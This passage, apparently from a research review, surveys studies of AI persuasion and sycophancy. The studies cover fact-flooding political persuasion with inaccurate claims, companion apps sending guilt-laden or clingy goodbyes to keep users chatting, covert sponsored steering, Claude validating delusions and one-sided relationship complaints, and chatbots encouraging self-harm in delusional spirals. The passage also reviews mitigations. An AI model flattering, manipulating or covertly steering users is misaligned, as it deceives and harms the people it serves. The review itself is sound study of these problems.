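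Existing methods for detecting manipulation did worse, and their scores correlated poorly with how much people's beliefs changed. This fits DeepMind's finding that manipulative language is a poor guide to influence. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and others in which a covert incentive alone pushed people towards harmful choices nearly as effectively as one combined with explicit psychological strategies.

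An assistant with a hidden aim can also influence users while helping them write. Srivastav and colleagues, whose own study of covert influence didn't measure effects on people, describe an experiment by Jakesch and others (2023) in which a writing assistant favoured one side of an issue. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

### Persuasion through sheer quantity of facts

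*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI systems persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a given position and measured how far people's views moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

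The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving people plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

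The claims became less accurate as their number rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy. An AI system with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

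Training had similar effects. In one method, a reward model scored at least 12 possible replies by how much it predicted each would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. The score included no separate reward for accuracy.

| Change to the model | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
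| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations | No reliable change | +4.9 points |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling a model to make up information | No reliable change | −2.5 points |

The comparison between versions of GPT-4o bears most directly on unintended influence. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed between them, but there is no sign that it meant to make the model more politically persuasive or less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed both versions to persuade, however, so the comparison shows a change in what the model could do when asked, not in how often it tried to persuade.

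The quantity of evidence seems to have persuaded listeners, rather than falsehood itself. The model told to fabricate made more false claims but persuaded no more listeners, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models under pressure to produce more evidence seem to have become less careful about whether it was true.

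This can work only if listeners don't challenge false claims. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, so a model making 25 claims would make one roughly every 20 seconds. Few people could check claims at that speed, and a listener who already trusted the model would have little reason to try. The researchers estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points while making about 22 claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

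Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that this ability to produce information instantly could make AI systems more persuasive than the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested the idea against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive. Those contests were in writing, where a model's speed is a particular advantage.

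### Keeping people in the conversation

Some companies earn more when people use their products for longer. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer AI companions for friendship or romance, and make money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

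Researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps, each after a short conversation. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some claimed to need the user, and others pretended to physically hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. GPT-4o played the user and the researchers supplied the parting words, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as real.

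Unlike most of the persuasion experiments, this study tested commercial products that the researchers hadn't instructed to manipulate, so it measures their propensity to do so. It can't show where the behaviour came from. Developers may have written it into the instructions, training may have rewarded longer conversations, or the models may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. Since training on heart reactions taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too often, training on how long people stay could plausibly teach a chatbot to put off goodbyes.

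De Freitas and colleagues tested how well manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

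| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Saying that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Mentioning one more thing it wanted to say | 98 seconds | 43 |

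Curiosity explained much of the effect of the message that hinted at something unsaid, while anger led some people to reply to the other messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

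The most effective message was also one of the least resented. A company that monitored complaints would probably notice a companion that role-plays grabbing users by the arm, but could easily miss one that always has one more thing to say. If training also rewarded time on the app, the second habit would probably become more common.

People stayed less than a minute and a half longer than with the neutral farewell. Each person had a single conversation with an unfamiliar companion, and the researchers didn't test whether people returned more often.

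### Advertising inside an answer

Advertising gives the companies behind general assistants a similar conflict of interest. The user wants the product that suits her best, while the company may earn more if she buys something else. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

How much this conflict matters depends partly on where the advertising appears. *LLMAdBench* (2026) says that OpenAI and Perplexity leave the assistant's answer unchanged and show a matching advertisement separately, so the answer can still serve the user. If advertisers can influence the answer itself, it becomes difficult to tell the advice from the sales pitch.

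In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

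| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them higher in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed them first in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Told the chatbot to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Told it to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Told it to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

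Showing sponsored books first in a chat did not reliably change how often people chose them compared with the search page, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled that rate. The rate fell when people saw a warning and labels, though the drop could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its intent, it was less persuasive but still much more effective than placement alone, and hardly anyone noticed the persuasion.

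Whether participants were worse off is less clear. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no worse than the others. Participants offered a dollar in exchange for their book were about equally likely to keep it in every group. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of those in the persuasion groups changed their minds on balance, compared with about 1% in the search group. A real advertiser might have more reason to promote a book that few people would otherwise buy.

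*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by other researchers of 23 leading models. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. In the paper's own tests of 12 models, the most effective short request from the user, which asked for a comparison, almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations, though this helps only users who think to ask.

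A company could also end up with such an assistant without deciding to steer anyone. Suppose a travel site tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one that produces more bookings. The winning version might be better at finding suitable hotels, or better at talking people into unsuitable ones that pay a higher commission. *TourMart* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of bookings can't distinguish between the two. If the site keeps choosing winners this way, its assistant can become steadily more manipulative while its measured results improve.

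Labels can't cover every form of steering either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells someone to invest in a good treadmill because the leading manufacturer has paid for such advice. The answer needn't name a brand, so there may be no product to label as sponsored. An assistant could likewise tell a tired user about vitamin deficiencies instead of sleep because a supplement company benefits.

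### Effects that fade, and effects that help

Much of the persuasion in these studies may wear off. One month after the first political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of GPT-4o's original effect had gone, though the 36% to 42% that remained was long-lasting for a conversation of about nine minutes. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the fear that an assistant will find the perfect argument for each user. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

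Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid study. This limits what a campaign could achieve by inviting people to talk to its chatbot, but it offers less protection when the influence occurs in a conversation people already wanted to have, such as one about which book to read.

Persuasion can also leave people better informed. Shen and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite an experiment by Hewitt and others with 4,088 Americans, in which language models moved opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue in depth before giving their view. But in 2026, Costello and other researchers reported that language models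 can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

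## How often does this happen in ordinary use, and who is harmed?

Experiments show what an assistant can do to people in situations that researchers have set up. To find out how often it happens in ordinary use, researchers need real conversations, which are private and which few people outside the companies can see. The first large study came mainly from Anthropic, which examined its own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. (Its lead author also led the 2023 study of sycophancy described in Section 2.)

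### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways in which a conversation can "disempower" someone. They illustrate them with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she knows what the forest is, but the assistant pressures her into ranking economic needs above nature, which isn't what she really cares about.
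- **Action distortion:** she knows the facts and her own mind, but has the assistant write her public comment, and it doesn't express her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did after the chat, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. That creates potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

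A small Claude model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Other software grouped and summarised similar conversations so that researchers could see patterns without reading anybody's chats. The rates below come from the study and Anthropic's summary of it.

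| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of about 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

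The severe rates are less certain than they look. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, small errors can also change the rates substantially. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported for beliefs. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues advise treating the results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

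### What the flagged conversations had in common

Most of the potential for false beliefs came from sycophantic validation, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know. Fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Other users came to believe they were prophets or divine beings. These conversations usually escalated as each confirmation became the basis for a larger claim, much as in the simulated spirals of Section 5.

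The most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner a narcissist, though it had heard only one side of the quarrel and couldn't know. Many of the distorted value judgements were similar. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "gaslighting" and told them to leave. A loyal relative might well say the same things after hearing the same story, and the study doesn't compare Claude with human advisers.

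In conversations with potential for action distortion, Claude most often wrote complete scripts for personal matters. Some users repeatedly had it write romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They often sent the messages unchanged and came back for more.

In all three groups, users usually asked for what they got and seldom objected to it. This differs from the hidden steering in Section 7, where the assistant had an aim of its own. Anthropic describes the usual pattern as people handing over their judgement and Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

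The problem was most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The figure for relationships is nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. The average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone asking about a marriage.

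### Which users are most at risk

The researchers also rated four conditions that they expected to make disempowerment more likely:

| Condition | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
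| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to its judgement completely | 1 in 3,900 |

Potential distortion and signs of actual distortion both generally became more common as each condition became more severe. The signs of actual distortion were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating the AI as an authority. However, the same model rated both the users' condition and the distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

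Severely vulnerable users often had several troubles at once, such as bereavement, debt and illness. Most people in the vulnerable group still had some human support, though with gaps. About a quarter of those who depended heavily on Claude had no working support from other people, either because none was available or because they had rejected it.

### From potential to actual harm

To estimate actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs within the conversation that a user had adopted a false belief or taken a step they regretted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. That is about one for every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one for every 50 with the same level of potential for action distortion.

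Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Some of them ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money.

The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. They are probably right, but the automated ratings could also have produced false alarms, and a person who reports ending a relationship may have had good reasons. The study found no cases of actual value judgement distortion in the main sample. This isn't reassuring, because someone who has gradually taken on an assistant's values would not necessarily notice.

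### Users liked these conversations

A second sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so differences in how users rate subjects such as relationships and coding don't fully explain it.

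The ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. It is more informative that users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average, as one would expect if they hadn't realised the belief was false. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss users who had become convinced of a conspiracy, even if it heard from those who regretted sending a text message.

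Users clicked to rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. But the finding is consistent with the experiments in Section 3, in which shoppers rated a misleading assistant highly until they learned what they had bought.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, which the researchers had selected because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. The frequency of such answers hardly changed when the researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, although it should have fallen steadily if the reward model penalised them.

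On these prompts, the reward model barely favored or penalized disempowering replies. Training on it would probably not have made the problem much worse, as training on raw clicks might, but it would not have removed the problem either. The reward model's real effect is hard to determine because the AI grader that identified disempowering replies was inconsistent. It sometimes passed a reply only because the reply included a phrase such as "but you know best".

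### The unexplained rise during 2025

In the sample of rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued gradually over several months instead of appearing all at once, so the new models may not be the cause.

Personal subjects also became more common over the year, but that explains only part of the rise, because the rate increased within those subjects too. Users mentioned more personal troubles, perhaps because they became more comfortable confiding in Claude or because different people started leaving ratings.

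Better models could even have caused the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 potentially disempowering ones and 400 complaints about broken code. If a new model halves the complaints, the 50 conversations become 6.25% of the total instead of 5%, even though their number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

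### Chat logs from people with delusions

A random week of conversations contains few of the worst cases and only fragments of each. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. Mehta and colleagues apparently modelled messages from the same 19 people in the work described in Section 5. Some came to the study through a support group and some through journalists who had reported their stories. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

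The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 labels, its labels matched those of the majority of human readers 78% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as a person, and about 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Around half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and a similar number discussed the chatbot's supposed sentience. Chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as very important in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

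The most quoted result is that sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, though another passage of the same paper gives more than 80%. That total includes summaries of what the user had just said, which appeared in 36.3% of messages. Good listeners also summarise, so the inflated praise is better evidence of a problem.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. But the users who were already most absorbed may have been the most likely to turn romantic, so this doesn't show that romance kept people talking.

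The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, which happened in 82 messages, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often they encouraged it. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

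These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and those users may have received just as much praise. People in the early stages of a delusion may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes the lead author, Jared Moore, as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

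Two other sources make it less likely that the pattern is limited to people who came forward. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The random sample of conversations with Claude, a different company's assistant, contained the same persecution stories and grandiose identities.

### Cases before the courts

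Some of the most serious allegations are still before the courts. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before one judge in San Francisco. In one, the father of a 15-year-old boy who died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations, romanticised death and failed to raise the alarm when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

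Other plaintiffs allege different kinds of harm. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If his account is right, his case is closer to the misplaced trust described in Section 1 than to delusion, because he believed the chatbot was competent when it was only fluent.

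Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from stricter product liability rules. A lawyer in the litigation says that companies deliberately put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If a court agreed with the lawyer, the term "benign misalignment" would not fit these cases.

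### People who say they gained

Studies of harm leave out most users. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Participants recorded video diaries about their use in the spring of 2025, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for about two hours at home or at work.

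People most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A parent of an autistic child had learned enough to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. A woman in Singapore said her pay was rising and her colleagues respected her because a chatbot had helped her prepare emails and meetings. Others said chatbots helped them understand their feelings or talk to people they found difficult.

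Errors did little to change these habits. A chatbot told one business owner it would make her a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting she discovered that it couldn't. She kept using it because she felt it had also helped her leave a religious cult. A medical student said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable," after a chatbot invented a figure in its investment advice.

Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust poorly explains why people use chatbots, because their participants weighed the benefits against the consequences of errors. This is a fair objection to blaming every harm on over-trust. However, the medical student noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange. People can also say they distrust a chatbot and still act on what it tells them, as the students in Section 4 did when they followed an adviser they had rated unreliable.

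People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One American woman was working several jobs after losing a parent and drifting away from her friends. She called the chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues would probably have rated her as vulnerable and attached. The people who feel they benefit most in this study are therefore the same kind of people whom Sharma and colleagues count as most at risk.

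Both descriptions could be true of the same person, and feelings alone can't settle the matter. The bakery owner from Section 1 would also have said she felt more capable the week she signed her lease. One musician in the study said it felt as though the AI was "invested in my growth". Alignment trust feels like this whether or not it is deserved. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. They also recruited only current daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. The delusion study had the opposite gap, since it didn't include contented users.

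*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who regularly sought emotional support from chatbots, through diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. The study suggests that their trust grew as the chatbot's replies became more personal and as they felt in control of the conversation. The same warm, personal language also seemed to make them less mindful that they were talking to a machine.

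The evidence that users benefit is mixed. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use that found no discernible long-term improvement in wellbeing. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of a chatbot built for therapy, in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than those on a waiting list.

### Choosing to defer

Some users may deliberately let an assistant decide for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They add that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their method can't distinguish deliberate deference from a loss of control, so someone who regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts gets a moderate rating for value judgements even if they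 have thought carefully about why they ask.

A stronger argument for deference is the one from Section 4, that people do best to follow an assistant that is right more often than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers a philosophical version, in which the authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this for AI systems, partly because they don't hesitate or show doubt as a struggling human expert might, so users can't easily tell when they have gone wrong. He proposes that people should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of these conditions applies:

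- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has relevant reasons that the system probably hasn't considered.

These conditions allow a radiologist to rely heavily on a well-tested program for reading scans, but they count against deferring to a general assistant about a marriage. No track record shows that assistants can judge the motives of a husband who isn't in the conversation, and there is good evidence that they tend to side with the person asking. The user also knows years of history that she hasn't told the assistant.

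Relying on an assistant is also harder to justify on questions of value, because it can't have a better record than its user on what she herself cares about. She may still choose to be guided by it, as people are by a priest or a parent, and respect for her autonomy is a reason to let her. But her choice is poorly informed if she thinks the assistant is a neutral judge and doesn't know that training may have rewarded it for pleasing her. The appeal to autonomy hardly works for beliefs, because people who ask whether their neighbours are spying on them want to know the truth and haven't agreed to be told a comforting or exciting falsehood.

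### Whether newer models do better

Both collections of conversations end by January 2026 and mostly involve models that companies have since replaced. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but had too little data to say which was worse. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

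The claim that Claude has become less sycophantic is hard to reconcile with the rise in flagged conversations during 2025 if sycophancy alone explains that rise. But Claude could flatter users in a smaller share of conversations and still mislead more people if personal and painful questions, such as whether to leave a partner, increased faster than its answers improved.

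## What reduces the harm?

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detailed evidence of a decline in flattery. Anthropic measured how often Claude flattered people who wanted advice about their own lives, then trained new models to do it less.

### Training on the conversations that went wrong

Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they fancied. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these.

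Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Claude's replies on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of all conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they came up more often, and its figures imply that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

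Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. But pushback can't be the main reason the sycophancy rate was 16 points higher in relationship conversations than overall. If it had the same effect on every subject, six extra points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy. Hearing only one side of a story, which Anthropic also mentions, may matter more.

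Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that copied the ways users had pushed back, including criticising Claude's first assessment and giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic used the graded replies in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time.

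Anthropic tested the result on conversations that people had shared through the feedback buttons and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation from partway through, as though it had written the earlier replies, which is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved across the other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

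Anthropic ran these tests on models and graded them with its own model, although staff checked a small number of the grades by hand. The company acknowledges that it can't say how much the new data contributed, because many other things changed between versions. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new models. Some of the earlier failures were probably bad luck, so a model with the same tendencies would avoid some of them on a second attempt. If Opus 4.6 had produced many of those failures, this would exaggerate the improvement. The transcripts also can't show whether anyone made a better decision as a result.

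Outside tests suggest that developers can influence this behaviour. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots using the same fictional user, who had symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model gave calming responses. Luke Nicholls, the study's lead author, told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure". The differences between companies support that view, but they don't show which design choices caused them.

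### A penalty for agreeing

Anthropic used an AI grader in place of human raters for its new training data. Shapira and colleagues would keep the human ratings and correct the reward that developers derive from them. They would subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward for each answer that endorses a user's false belief. With β again standing for the strength of the pull towards the starting model, the right penalty is

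λ = β × ln(*M*₁ / *M*₀),

where *M*₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) over agreeing answers and *M*₀ is the same average over correcting answers. If the result is negative, training was already making the model less agreeable, and the penalty is zero.

In the Section 2 example, training raised the frequency of the agreeable wrong answer from 40% to 83%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.20 for this case, which cancels that answer's advantage and keeps its frequency at 40%.

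The necessary penalty is less obvious when the answers vary in quality. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while half of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other half, which are beautifully written, have 0.8. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.4. If β is 1, training pressure is weak and no penalty is needed. If β is 0.1, the pressure is stronger, training favours the beautifully written agreeing answers, and the formula gives a penalty of about 0.23. A developer who compared only the average rewards would not see that a penalty was needed.

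Shapira and colleagues prove that their method changes the trained model the least of any method that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They measure this change by KL divergence, a standard way to calculate how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model should therefore keep as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings, such as how to explain things clearly.

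However, the proof doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest. A model that already endorsed false beliefs 40% of the time would still do so, and the evidence in Section 2 suggests that some models acquire much of their sycophancy before this stage. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average.

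The hardest part is detecting agreement. During training, another program must recognise that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the mistake, and people often only hint at what they believe. Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". A model that replies that the user did nothing wrong contradicts their stated belief but probably tells them what they hoped to hear. A simple detector would count this as a correction. Training against an imperfect detector could then teach the model the kinds of flattery it misses, much as the filtered training in Section 3 taught a model to talk customers out of their trips.

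Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their correction, but they cite an experiment that tested a similar penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted an agreement score from the reward and then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, which made the answers less sycophantic. Nobody has shown that the mathematically ideal correction keeps more of the benefits of training than a rough penalty does.

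### Changing the instructions

Changing a model's standing instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested this approach on eight versions of Google's Gemini, using 350 prompts designed to elicit agreement or praise. Some prompts contained false claims, some asked for help with something unethical, and others demanded compliments. In one, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. A model called the user a visionary and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci.

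Each version answered with no special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure that made it check the facts and decide on its position before answering. An AI judge rated the sycophancy of each reply from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

| Instructions | Average sycophancy | Replies that refused or challenged the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 87.7% |
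| Short order | 1.16 | 99.9% |
| Longer procedure | 1.42 | 99.4% |

The short order had its largest effect on demands for praise, where the average rating fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Keough reports this as a 60.9% reduction, which refers to the severity of the flattery, not the number of replies that contained it. Since the scale starts at 1, the order achieved about 88% of the largest possible reduction. The printed version of the order has five sentences, although Keough calls it a one-sentence prompt.

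The short order worked better than the longer procedure in seven of the eight versions. Keough suspects that a long procedure gives a model more chances to justify being nice, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

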